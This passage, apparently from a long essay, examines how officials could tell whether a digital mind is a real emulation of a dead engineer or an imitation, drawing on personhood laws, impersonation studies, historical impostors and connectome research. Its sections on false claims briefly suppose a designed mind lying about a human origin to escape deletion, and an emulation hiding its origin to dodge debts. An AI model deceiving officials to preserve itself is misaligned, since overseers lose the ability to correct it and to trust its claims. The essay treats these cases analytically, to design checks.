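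Idaho passed its law first, in 2022, after the bill's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but does not define these terms. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, legislators and rule-making agencies to grant or recognise personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence. It defines "human being" as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but does not define "artificial intelligence".

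Lawyers in both states could therefore dispute whether an emulation counts as artificial intelligence. The emulation's lawyer could say that its intelligence developed naturally in a human head and that a company merely copied it. The other side could reply that any mind running on a computer is artificial, or that the computer is an inanimate object.

Utah's definition of a human being does not settle whether an emulation can have personhood. The statute lists the things that cannot have personhood, rather than reserving it for human beings. It mentions human beings only in the last item, which covers members of any "taxonomic domain" other than human beings. That item probably does not cover an emulation, which has no obvious place in biological classification. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, described a broader aim to a Senate committee: "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and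 that's it." A judge who gave weight to that remark might well rule against the emulation.

Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, is much clearer. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, it excludes artificial intelligence, software programs, algorithms, computer hardware and all kinds of machines from the state code's definition of "person". Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists chatbots running for office and robots appointed as chief executives among the reasons for the law. The wording would also cover an emulation, which is a software program, though neither a chatbot nor a robot.

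Most of the other proposals resemble one of these laws. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list and definitions, so they would leave the same uncertainty about emulations. Ohio's bill declares that no AI system is conscious. It would also bar AI systems from being spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. If a court applied this ban to the engineer's emulation, she would lose her patents even if no one disputed her human origin.

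These laws create different incentives for fraud. In Tennessee, a digital mind would not gain personhood by claiming a human origin, because a real emulation would not have it either. In Utah or Idaho, "I am not artificial intelligence, I am a copied human" might be the only argument that could exempt a digital mind from the ban, and a designed mind could make it as easily as an emulation. These two bans, meant to keep machines from becoming persons, may therefore give designed minds a reason to claim they were once human.

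The laws could change before anyone builds an emulation. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026. But The Regulatory Review found no expiry date or provision for scientific review in any of the nine states' laws, so some may still be in force when the first emulation is built.

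### Who would gain from a false claim

A designed mind could have the most at stake. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners delete obsolete minds often and run newer ones on the same hardware. If the law protected only emulations from this, a designed mind that did not want to be deleted would have a reason to claim it came from a human donor. By the ontogeny principle, if that mind were just as conscious as an emulation, it would be lying to get protection it deserved anyway. An official would still have to reject the claim, but severe punishment would be hard to justify.

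A maker could charge more for a program by presenting it as an emulation of an engineer than by saying it was trained on her letters. The maker might also use personhood to avoid blame. If a bridge failed, the consulting firm could say its engineer was a legal person who answered for her own mistakes. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill against AI personhood raised a similar concern, saying the bill would stop companies from shifting accidents "onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review. The state's House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but the last step that PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists is its arrival on the Senate's agenda in April.

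A mind with rights can resign, which makes personhood a drawback for an honest maker. A dishonest maker could avoid this by designing a mind that never wants to resign, and would then have an obedient employee with a human's legal standing. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a mind's creators can engineer it to consent to whatever they ask.

An heir could gain by either hiding or faking human origin. If the emulation of the engineer is legally the same person, her brother inherits nothing, so he has a reason to insist that it is only software. If he controls the computer running an imitation of her, he may prefer to present it as his sister and manage her money through it. Her creditors might also back that claim, since she would still owe them money if she were alive. The people who knew her best, whose testimony a court would most want, may therefore have a financial interest in the answer.

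A political faction would need many minds that could register to vote, and would care little about which particular donors they were linked to. Under a rule of one vote per donor, each mind would need a different human past. This fraud would cost more than copying one emulation, but it could give the faction control of a government.

### Hiding a human origin

The owner of a real emulation might want to conceal its origin and present it as an ordinary AI system. If the law protected emulations, an employer might owe an emulated engineer wages and need her permission for each new copy. If the employer passed her off as ordinary software, it would pay only for electricity and hardware. The victim of this concealment may be a conscious person.

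Bostrom and Shulman write that such abuse could be easy because someone could create, imprison, mistreat or copy a digital mind entirely inside a computer, where nobody else would see it. They compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. Muzyka expects that people who owned uploads as property would alter them severely to prevent aggression or depression. An owner who wanted to hide an emulation's origin could similarly alter it to remove its donor's name and memories.

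A more careful firm could avoid lying by training a distilled mind on the engineer's answers, deleting the emulation and selling the new network as a designed system. It could then truthfully say that the product was not an emulation. The law's treatment of distillation would determine whether the firm still owed anything to the engineer or to the mind that replaced her.

In one respect, concealing a human origin is easier than faking one. A mind that claims human origin has to ask for something, which gives an official a chance to check the claim, while a hidden emulation can stay in a private data centre for years without anyone asking what it is. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that society must be able to monitor privately owned computers powerful enough to run minds. They suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report whether it had found a crime, and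 then erase its memory of everything else. They add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

An emulation might also conceal its own origin. If the law regarded the engineer's emulation as the same person, the emulation would be responsible for her debts and might have to answer for her crimes. It could try to avoid both by passing as a designed mind. An owner would have less reason to hide an emulation's origin in a state with a law like Tennessee's, because the emulation would not legally be a person there even if its origin were known.

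### When a forged origin pays

A forged passport serves one traveller. A forged scan record could serve every copy of a mind, because all the copies trace their origin to the same scan. Let n be the number of copies, B the gain from each, C the cost of the forgery, p the chance that somebody detects it, and F the penalty. Assume that detection voids every copy's status and the whole gain with it. On average, the fraud pays when

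n × B × (1 − p) > C + p × F

Suppose that B is 10, C is 500 and F is 2,000, in any unit of money, and that p is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 500 + 1,800 = 2,300. Each copy adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the left-hand side, so the fraud pays only above 2,300 copies. That is far too many people to smuggle through on one passport, but it could be a modest number of programs. With 10,000 copies, the forger can expect to make 7,700, even if investigators catch nine forgeries in ten.

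Doubling the fine to 4,000 raises the threshold only to 4,100 copies. Better detection does more. If investigators caught 99 forgeries in 100, the forger would need more than 24,800 copies to profit. A fine for each copy would work best. At a 90% chance of detection, any fine above about 1.11 per copy makes each extra copy lose money on average, so the fraud is unprofitable at any size. The forger must be able to pay the fine. It also has to fall on the maker rather than the copies because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, the threat of personal punishment does not deter minds built to sacrifice themselves for a cause.

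The assumption that detection voids the whole gain favors the investigators, because votes are hard to take back after a government has taken office. If the fraud is discovered only then, the faction keeps the full 10 per copy, and the threshold falls from 2,300 copies to 230.

Making many copies can also work against the forger, because each copy might expose the forgery. Suppose that every copy independently has one chance in 1,000 of exposing the shared forgery. With the other figures unchanged, the fraud is now profitable only between about 70 and 2,300 copies, and most profitable at around 800. Beyond 800, the added risk of exposure outweighs the gain from another copy. This protection depends on somebody examining the copies. If officials check the original scan record once and admit every later copy on that basis, p stays the same however many copies there are.

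The same calculation applies to hiding an emulation's origin if B is what the owner saves on each copy by ignoring its rights. C could be close to zero because there may be nothing to forge, and p will be low if nobody inspects private computers. With no forgery cost, a 10% chance of detection and the same penalty, hiding the origin becomes profitable at the 23rd copy.

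## Interviews, memories and behaviour as evidence of origin

An official who doubts that the mind at the consulting firm is the dead engineer can start by interviewing it about its childhood, showing the transcript to the engineer's brother and watching how it behaves over several months. Families and courts have long tested human claimants in this way. To support a digital mind's claim, however, its answers must be ones that an emulation would give and a good imitation would not.

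### The Terasem experiment

*The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment* (2012), by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, describes a long-running attempt to judge digital copies of people. Terasem is a movement she co-founded to promote the extension of life through technology. Volunteers build a "mindfile", an archive of items such as photographs, videos, writing and answers to questions about their beliefs, feelings and memories. Future software, which Rothblatt calls "mindware", would turn each file into a digital version of its owner. A panel of psychologists would then interview this version over a year and judge how it compared with the person. Their findings would decide whether to reject the experiment's null hypothesis (the default assumption it tests), and either outcome would concern how well the digital version matched the person.

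Because the experiment involves no brain scan, it would produce an imitation trained on data, and a perfect result would show only that the imitation was very good. If someone secretly replaced it with a real emulation of the same volunteer, the psychologists would judge the emulation by the same standard, and the procedure would give them no way to detect the switch.

Rothblatt doesn't regard this as a flaw. In *Virtually Human* (2014) she argues that a person's identity lies in a pattern of thoughts, memories and feelings, so a close enough copy continues the person whatever it was built from. Under a law based on that view, a good enough imitation of the engineer could own her patents. But a law that gives rights to minds descended from scanned brains depends on whether a mind came from such a scan, which the Terasem panel would not investigate.

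Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, also defines identity by what an observer can detect, and proposes a way to measure it. A judge talks to the original and the clone and tries to pick out the original. If a is the fraction of correct choices, the judge's "distinguishing advantage" is |2a − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. A judge who always picks the clone also scores 1, because being wrong every time requires detecting some difference. Brunet stresses that the result depends on the judge and the length of the test, so a spouse given a year might detect a clone that fooled a stranger for ten minutes.

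### How well AI systems imitate named people

In an early test, researchers trained the language model GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, then showed people his answer to each question alongside four from the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

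In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 American adults who, unlike Dennett, had not published a great deal. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life and opinions, and they also completed surveys and played economic games for money. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer as each person would. They withheld the answers they were testing and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

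On the General Social Survey, a long-established American questionnaire, simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched people's answers 72.8% of the time. The participants gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the simulations are less impressive than the comparison with human consistency suggests. In the economic games, simulations with the interviews and surveys did no better than those based only on age, sex and other demographic details.

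A forger might not need the whole interview. Simulations that relied on interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% accuracy on the survey when a random 80% of each transcript was removed. Simulations given a bullet-point summary without the person's own phrasing scored 68.7%. Half an hour of the engineer talking about her life might be enough to predict many of her opinions.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker matches. Its "digital twins" were language models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, it compared the twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of how close their answers were to the humans' answers, but a model told nothing about the person scored 73.4%. The average correlation across people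 between a twin's answer and its human's was only 0.20. The twins might correctly predict that most people would dislike an article but be poor at predicting which of them would dislike it most.

The apparent conflict between these results is partly explained by what each study tested. Peng and colleagues used unfamiliar tasks, whereas the General Social Survey asks about subjects, such as religion and politics, that people had often discussed in their interviews. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and contained enough to infer the answer to about four in ten more. Their best simulations did capture individual differences on the survey, matching the actual person's answers more often than those of a generic simulation. Together, the two studies fit the prediction that an imitation of the engineer would do worse on the boat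 than on anything in her archive.

Imitating a person in conversation is harder than matching their answers to a questionnaire. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with someone they knew or with an AI imitation of that person. The best imitation used a small model trained on the person's messages, with a separate system for retrieving memories. Participants thought they were talking to the real person in 44.4% of conversations with this imitation, and in only 70.5% of conversations with the actual person. Training a model of this kind cost less than five dollars in computing.

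Judges are much harder to fool when they know the person well. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Judges ranked a shuffled set of replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven friends put the real reply first more often than any of the imitations. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, preferred some of the imitations to the real replies. An official with a file on the engineer is closer to the strangers than to the friends. Both this study and *IMPersona* used models far smaller than the best now available, so their results probably understate what a well-funded forger could do.

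The newest experiment, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), compared an AI imitation of its lead author with humans. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model, was given an archive of 434,085 messages to and from him, together with his autobiography and personality test results. His friends then spent up to ten minutes discussing an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on a skyscraper, with two anonymous partners, and picked the one they thought was him. They picked the AI over another friend pretending to be him in 7 rounds out of 10, and picked him over the AI in 13 out of 20, a distinguishing advantage of 0.3. With so few rounds, neither result is statistically distinguishable from guessing.

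The friends could not ask personal questions, such as what one of them had given another for a birthday, because these would have made the game too easy. The restriction makes sense in a study of conversational style, but it excluded the questions an investigator would most want to ask. Shared memories sometimes came up anyway. One friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI had the same opportunity to mention the city and didn't.

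### What a pass is worth

Suppose an official designs a demanding memory interview, and 95% of real emulations and 90% of good imitations pass it. These are invented figures, but they show why a high pass rate among real emulations is not enough. The value of a pass depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the mind is an emulation divided by its probability if the mind is an imitation:

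odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If the official initially put the probability that the mind was an emulation at 50%, a pass would raise it to just over 51%.

A failure is more informative than a pass. Real emulations fail 5% of the time and imitations 10%, so a failure halves the odds that a mind is a real emulation. If the odds were even, the probability falls to 33%. But rejecting every mind that fails would deny rights to one real emulation in 20, which may have failed because a scanning error damaged its memories.

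Repeating the interview is also of limited help. Even if the interviews were independent, a mind would have to pass 43 in a row for a tenfold increase in the odds that it is a real emulation, and only about 11% of real emulations would manage that. They would not be independent, because an imitation that passed the first interview by drawing on a good archive could use the same archive in the second. Its maker could also rehearse with thousands of mock interviews and submit only a version that passed them. The proportion of imitations passing the official's interview might then rise well above 90%, and a pass could become worthless as evidence or even count slightly against the mind's claim.

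The results from Shi and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If the living person stands in for a perfect emulation, a pass in the study's three-minute chat has a likelihood ratio of 70.5 / 44.4, or about 1.6. That would raise even odds to a probability of 61%. An emulation with gaps in its memory would probably do worse than the living person, which would lower the ratio.

### Three human claimants

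Long before language models, impostors passed tests that relatives and neighbours thought only the real person could pass. In 1556 Arnaud du Tilh arrived in the French village of Artigat and claimed to be Martin Guerre, a peasant who had left eight years earlier. He knew people's names and recalled events from Martin's past. Martin's wife accepted him, and they lived together for about three years before Martin's uncle, who had quarrelled with him over property, took him to court. Martin's sisters supported him, but the village shoemaker pointed out that his feet were smaller than Martin's. The appeal judges in Toulouse were inclined to believe du Tilh until the real Martin appeared. Martin answered some questions about his own past less well than du Tilh had, but his family recognised him. Du Tilh confessed before his execution in 1560.

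Judged on memory alone, du Tilh might have won. The case turned on the arrival of the original, and a dead donor cannot arrive.

Roger Tichborne, heir to an English baronetcy, disappeared at sea in 1854. His mother refused to believe he was dead and advertised for news of him. In 1866 a butcher from Wagga Wagga in Australia came forward, and she accepted him as her son even though he could not speak French, the language of Roger's childhood. The claimant hired former soldiers from Roger's regiment as servants and learned details of regimental life from them, which helped him persuade others. In court, a school friend testified that Roger had a tattoo on his arm, which the claimant did not have. Investigators also traced the claimant's earlier life and identified him as Arthur Orton, a butcher's son from London. A jury convicted him of perjury in 1874. Roger's mother sincerely believed the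 claimant was her son, but she badly wanted her son back, and the engineer's brother might make the same mistake.

Anna Anderson was harder to disprove. She was rescued from a Berlin canal in 1920 and later claimed to be Grand Duchess Anastasia, a daughter of the last Russian tsar. Anastasia had died with her family in 1918, but nobody had yet found the bodies. Some people who had known the family believed Anderson, and experts who compared photographs and handwriting supported her. German courts considered her case for more than 30 years, and it ended in 1970 without establishing whether she was Anastasia. In 1994, ten years after her death, scientists tested tissue that a Virginia hospital had kept from an operation. Its DNA did not match that of the tsar's family, but it did match a relative of Franziska Schanzkowska, a Polish factory worker who had gone missing in 1920.

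DNA testing succeeded because DNA is physical evidence of descent, which Anderson could not learn or rehearse. The photographs and handwriting had shown only resemblance. The Tichborne claimant could likewise be coached on stories about the regiment, but he could not acquire the tattoo or change his past through coaching.

### Secrets that nobody recorded

Some families now use shared secrets to check who is calling. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and partially sighted people prove their identity, describes one participant whose family agreed on private code words after scammers used AI-generated voices in fake emergency calls to older people she knew. Someone who clones a relative's voice still doesn't know the code word. The engineer and her brother already share a secret of this kind, the story of the borrowed boat.

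A correct answer about such a secret could be much stronger evidence than a general interview. Suppose that 80% of real emulations would remember the boat, while an imitation would invent the right details only 1% of the time. A correct answer would then multiply the odds that the mind is a real emulation by 80. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the maker has learned the story, imitations would answer correctly about 21% of the time, and the multiplier would fall below 4.

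| Test | Genuine minds that pass | Imitations that pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory interview (invented figures) | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Three-minute chat, from Shi and colleagues | 70.5% | 44.4% | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| Secret that nobody has leaked (invented figures) | 80% | 1% | 80 | 0.20 |
| Same secret with a one-in-five chance of a leak | 80% | 20.8% | 3.8 | 0.25 |

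The official also has to be able to check the answer. Anderson claimed that Anastasia's uncle, a German grand duke, had secretly visited Russia in 1916, while Germany and Russia were at war. Her supporters thought only someone close to the imperial family could have known this. The grand duke denied it, and nobody could show that the visit had happened, so the claim didn't prove that she was Anastasia.

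A secret in the Tichborne case was more useful. Before leaving England, Roger had given the family's steward a sealed paper. The claimant said it concerned the pregnancy of Roger's cousin. The steward had destroyed the paper, but the cousin had a copy, which instead contained a promise to build a chapel if she and Roger married. That check was possible only because Roger had written the secret down. If someone had shown the claimant the copy, he could have answered correctly, and his answer would have supported his claim.

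The engineer could avoid this trade-off by hiding an object before her death and telling no one where it was. If the mind led an official to the object, the official would not need a witness or a written answer. The test would work only once, and an impostor could still pass it with help from a spy or a lucky search. An emulation of the engineer that had lost the memory would also fail.

Even a perfect secret would not establish what kind of mind revealed it. If the firm had once run a real emulation of the engineer, it could have asked about the hidden object and trained a distilled mind on the answer. The distilled mind would then lead the official to the right place. So a correct answer is good evidence that the information came from the engineer, but much weaker evidence that the mind's structure was copied from her brain.

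### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Judging a mind's origin by its behaviour runs into a similar problem to relying on its memories. The worm-driven fly that appeared shortly after Eon's demonstration is an unusually clear example, because its makers knew where every part had come from. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) joined the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated fruit fly body. The worm has no legs and moves by wriggling.

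The fly body had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its parts. Software mixed their signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons normally detect. Activity then spread through a model of the worm's wiring, which the team left fixed. A separate neural network, called a decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 simulated motors that moved the fly's six legs.

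The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They rewarded the decoder for matching the recorded joint movements of real walking flies. The result walked very realistically, with the leg coordination of a fly. Its wiring came from a different animal, so its gait would have misled an observer about the wiring's origin.

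Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless and suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but they did not test this. In comments published by the journal eLife, a reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled version of the worm's connections or some other simple system. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that a random connectome would be an important comparison for anyone doing this kind of work.

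The missing comparison matters because the worm's wiring may have contributed to the walking. Two reviewers pointed out that wriggling and walking are both rhythmic, so the decoder could have been using a rhythm that the worm's circuits produce. One also suspected that other behaviours, such as navigating by sight, would be harder to produce from a worm's connectome. The experiment therefore shows that realistic walking can come from the wrong animal's wiring, but it doesn't show that the wiring made no difference.

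By extension, a company could put a real scan of a human brain inside a product and train a language model to turn the scan's activity into speech. If the language model had also learned from the engineer's letters, it might talk like her whatever the scan contributed, even if the scan was of someone else's brain. Customers would hear speech that sounded like the engineer's, and the company could truthfully advertise a mind with a human connectome running inside it.

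One reviewer asked how Brunton's team could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start that it contained a worm. An inspector with access to the company's software could scramble the scan's connections and repeat the interview. If the mind still told the story of the boat, the story must have come from something other than the pattern of those connections.

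## Comparing a digital mind's structure with a brain

If the mind loses the boat story when the inspector scrambles its connections, that doesn't prove the story came from a brain, because almost any network fails when someone rearranges the parts it was tuned around. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) used wiring from four real flies to train models of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. The models typically held a heading to within about a degree, but changing the strength of every connection by only 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. A designed mind could be just as fragile, so positive evidence of human origin has to come from features that only a brain would have supplied.

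### What to look for in the files

An inspector with full access to the mind's files could list every simulated neuron and connection and record all their activity while the mind talked. Biologists cannot do this with a living human brain.

A real emulation should contain the brain's cell types. Neurons of one type tend to connect to the same types of partner, and researchers now sort neurons by these patterns. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, report that the map of a male fly's right optic lobe revealed around 350 types of visual neuron missing from earlier literature. An inspector could sort a digital mind's neurons in the same way and compare the types and their proportions with a catalogue of human ones. Developers build a language model from many copies of a few standard components, so it doesn't need such types. The same inspection might expose a hidden emulation, since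 there would be no reason for ordinary software to contain human cell types.

Brain wiring also has unusual statistics. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, found that 29.89% of the connections in a male fly's nervous system are matched by one running the other way between the same two neurons. When they swapped connections at random while preserving how many each neuron sent and received, the figure fell to about 0.5%. An inspector needs only the list of connections to make this count.

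To check a known circuit, an inspector stimulates some of the mind's neurons and sees whether the expected ones respond. In a fly model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons should excite the motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. In a human emulation, an inspector might show the simulated eyes a moving edge and look for cells in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to one direction of movement.

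None of these checks would distinguish the engineer from her business partner, whose brain has the same cell types and circuits. To tell them apart, the inspector needs to know what is distinctive about one person's wiring, and nobody knows much about how wiring varies between people. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that even for the roundworm, there are too few connectomes to show much about how individuals differ.

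Errors in mapping can also look like individual differences. Yad and Nabila compared nine versions of the compass circuit, four from different flies and five from reprocessing those flies' data. Switching the program that detects synapses changed one fly's measured wiring by 78 to 83% of the smallest difference between two flies. If two maps of the engineer's brain were made with different software, an official comparing them might wrongly conclude that they came from two people.

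### What fly wiring has predicted

Testing circuits makes sense only if wiring is a good guide to activity. The best evidence that it is one comes from the brain model Eon later used, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). The model's only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse. The researchers tested 164 of its predictions about feeding and grooming on real flies, and 91% were correct. This may be where Andregg got his unexplained "91% behavior accuracy", although many of the predictions were about the responses of particular neurons rather than behavior.

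The 91% figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. In the largest test, the researchers used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies, one at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. But because only 14 types caused movement, predicting "no movement" every time would have been right in 87% of cases. Excluding this test, the model's accuracy was 84%. A comparison with shuffled wiring is more persuasive. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons excited the proboscis motor neuron in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones.

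In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 64 cell types involved in seeing motion. They didn't know the cells' electrical properties, so they trained 734 unknown values until the network could detect movement in videos. They did this 50 times, without using recordings of neural activity. The models' median prediction of whether a cell type prefers light or dark was correct for all 32 types whose preference was known from experiments.

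An individual model could still perform the task differently from a real fly. In one group of models, a cell type that detects upward motion in real flies preferred downward motion, yet these models performed almost as well as the correct ones (an average error of 5.316 against 5.297). Good performance with the right wiring therefore doesn't guarantee the right internal activity. But keeping only the models that matched this cell type's measured preference also selected the correct behaviour in two other cell types. A few recordings from the engineer's living brain might similarly rule out many wrong versions of her.

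A genuine map can also fail activity tests, so an official who treated every mismatch as fraud would reject real emulations. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) ran a fly's wiring inside a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, against 18% when the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners. However, only seven of 15 pathways with a known role met the criteria the researchers had set in advance. One that failed, part of the escape circuit, relies in real flies on an electrical link between two neurons. The connectome does not record this link, and the pathway worked when the researchers added it by hand. In another test, an odour activated 68% of a group of neurons in the learning centre, whereas only 5 to 10% of them respond in a living fly.

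### Matching activity instead of performance

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that testers should judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the original's, not by how well it does a task. An AI system succeeds if it finds its way through a maze efficiently, whatever its internal workings, but an emulation has to match the original's activity even when the original isn't doing a task. By that standard, testers would need to explain why an emulated engineer calculated loads faster and more accurately than the real one.

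Linssen and Koene propose a set of standard tests. Some would measure the network's activity, such as how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, how strongly their activity is correlated and whether particular sequences recur. Others would be psychological tests of memory, planning, language and attention, and questions about the person's past. The results should match the donor's, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. They suggest running the first tests right after the upload, before life without a body changes the person's goals and personality. They add that there is no agreed set of tests or pass mark, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient.

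Examiners could use these tests to check the donor's identity only if the engineer had taken the psychological tests and had her brain activity recorded before she died. A forger who obtained her results could train an imitation to reproduce them, so whoever held the records would need to keep some of them secret until the examination.

Methods for turning brain scans into working models are also hard to test, because nobody fully understands any real brain against which to check the results. Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* uses simulated tissue instead. Its software generates virtual neurons that form a working circuit, then produces the kind of data a microscope would have collected from them. Entrants try to reconstruct the circuit from the data. Because the organisers know the original circuit, they can score the reconstruction's structure, its activity and whether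 it performs the circuit's function. Later rounds use more complicated tissue.

A company that did well in the challenge would have shown that its method can recover a circuit the company has never seen, which would make its claims about real brains more believable. But it could win and still sell a network trained on the engineer's letters.

### A fly's wiring trained to walk

A company could instead use the right person's wiring but train everything around it. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with a fly in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. Their system, FlyGM, takes its connections and their strengths from the FlyWire connectome and keeps them fixed. Training sets a list of numbers describing each neuron's properties, the rule neurons use to update their states, and the networks that translate sensations into neural activity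 and neural activity into movement. FlyGM first learned to copy an ordinary AI controller and then improved by trial and error. It can make a simulated fly walk, turn and fly.

To find out whether the fly's wiring helped, the researchers trained other networks in the same way and compared the networks' average errors in the fly's direction in the hardest turning test.

| Network | Error in degrees |
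|---|---|
| Real wiring with real connection strengths | 8.29 |
| Real wiring with all strengths equal | 11.00 |
| Rewired, keeping each neuron's number of connections | 13.55 |
| Ordinary AI network | 13.90 |
| Random wiring | 125.36 |

The fly's wiring did best, but the comparison with the rewired network wasn't quite even, because the rewired network had equal connection strengths. When FlyGM also has equal strengths, the gap shrinks from 5.26 degrees to 2.55. About half of FlyGM's advantage therefore came from the fly's connection strengths and half from which of the fly's neurons connect to which.

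In other comparisons, some randomised networks have matched or beaten real wiring. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a connectome lost its advantage when compared with rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that some randomised networks outperformed the fly's own network on visual tasks, though the fly's network did best among those with similar limits on the amount and length of wiring.

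Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, offers one reason such results conflict. Modellers often adjust the values that a connectome leaves out until the real wiring works, and then give the same values to a shuffled version. Under this procedure, the real wiring in a model of the fly's learning centre beat the shuffled one by 9 percentage points on a memory test. It won by the same margin when Liu tuned each version separately, but lost by 9 points when Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from real flies. At the most realistic setting, the model with real wiring could not learn at all, which Liu attributes to the model rather than the fly. Some findings held under every procedure, including that keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning.

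Even if a network clearly performs better with an animal's real wiring than with altered wiring, that wouldn't show it is an emulation. Cho and colleagues kept a male fly's pattern of connections but retrained the strength of every connection, and taught the network to add whole numbers with sums up to 100. It answered 92.77% of unseen problems correctly, compared with 67.93% for rewired versions. Flies don't add numbers, so the score measures how useful the wiring is for a new purpose.

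FlyGM would pass any check of cell types or wiring statistics, because its connections are a fly's (unlike those of the worm-driven fly, whose wiring came from the wrong animal). However, its neurons change state by a rule learned in training, and nobody has shown that this rule matches the fly's own closely enough to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation. A company could build the same kind of hybrid from the engineer's connectome and train it to check bridge designs. The company could truthfully say that the model descended from a scan of her brain and that she was the donor, even though the model might remember nothing of her life.

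### Tissue kept from the donor

All of these checks use files that the company supplied. A stronger check would use part of the donor's brain. Nobody seems to have published a procedure for this, so what follows extrapolates from the methods of brain-mapping and forensic laboratories.

Some microscopes destroy each layer of tissue as they work, but others photograph thin slices that a laboratory can store. When the company scans the engineer's brain, an independent body could choose some slices at random and keep them. It could also keep a small unstained piece of the same brain, since the chemicals used for scanning can damage DNA.

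If someone later disputes the mind's origin, one laboratory compares DNA from the stored piece with a sample known to be the engineer's, perhaps from an old operation, as scientists did with Anna Anderson. It should also test the slices themselves, if enough DNA survives in them, because a company could store a piece of the engineer's brain beside slices of her business partner's. A second laboratory photographs the slices again without seeing the company's data. An inspector then checks whether the neurons and synapses in the new images appear in the same places in the mind's stored wiring.

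The match could be extremely strong evidence. Suppose the inspector checks 200 details, such as whether two particular fibres meet at a synapse. Imaging errors mean that the same tissue would agree with the stored wiring on 95% of them, while another person's would agree on 80% by chance. If 190 details agree, the likelihood ratio in favour of the engineer's tissue is

(0.95 / 0.80)¹⁹⁰ × (0.05 / 0.20)¹⁰ ≈ 140 million

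An unleaked secret about the boat gave a ratio of only 80. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the details as independent. Neighbouring details in a brain are not independent, so the real ratio would be lower, but the inspector could check thousands more details. Yad and Nabila's results suggest that both sets of images should go through the same software, because differences between programs could hide a true match.

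A match proves that the stored wiring came from the engineer's brain, but a company would also pass this test if it scanned her properly and then sold a network trained on her letters instead. The inspector would still have to confirm that the running program contains the stored wiring and that scrambling the wiring changes the program's answers.

### Lost tissue, edited minds and invented brains

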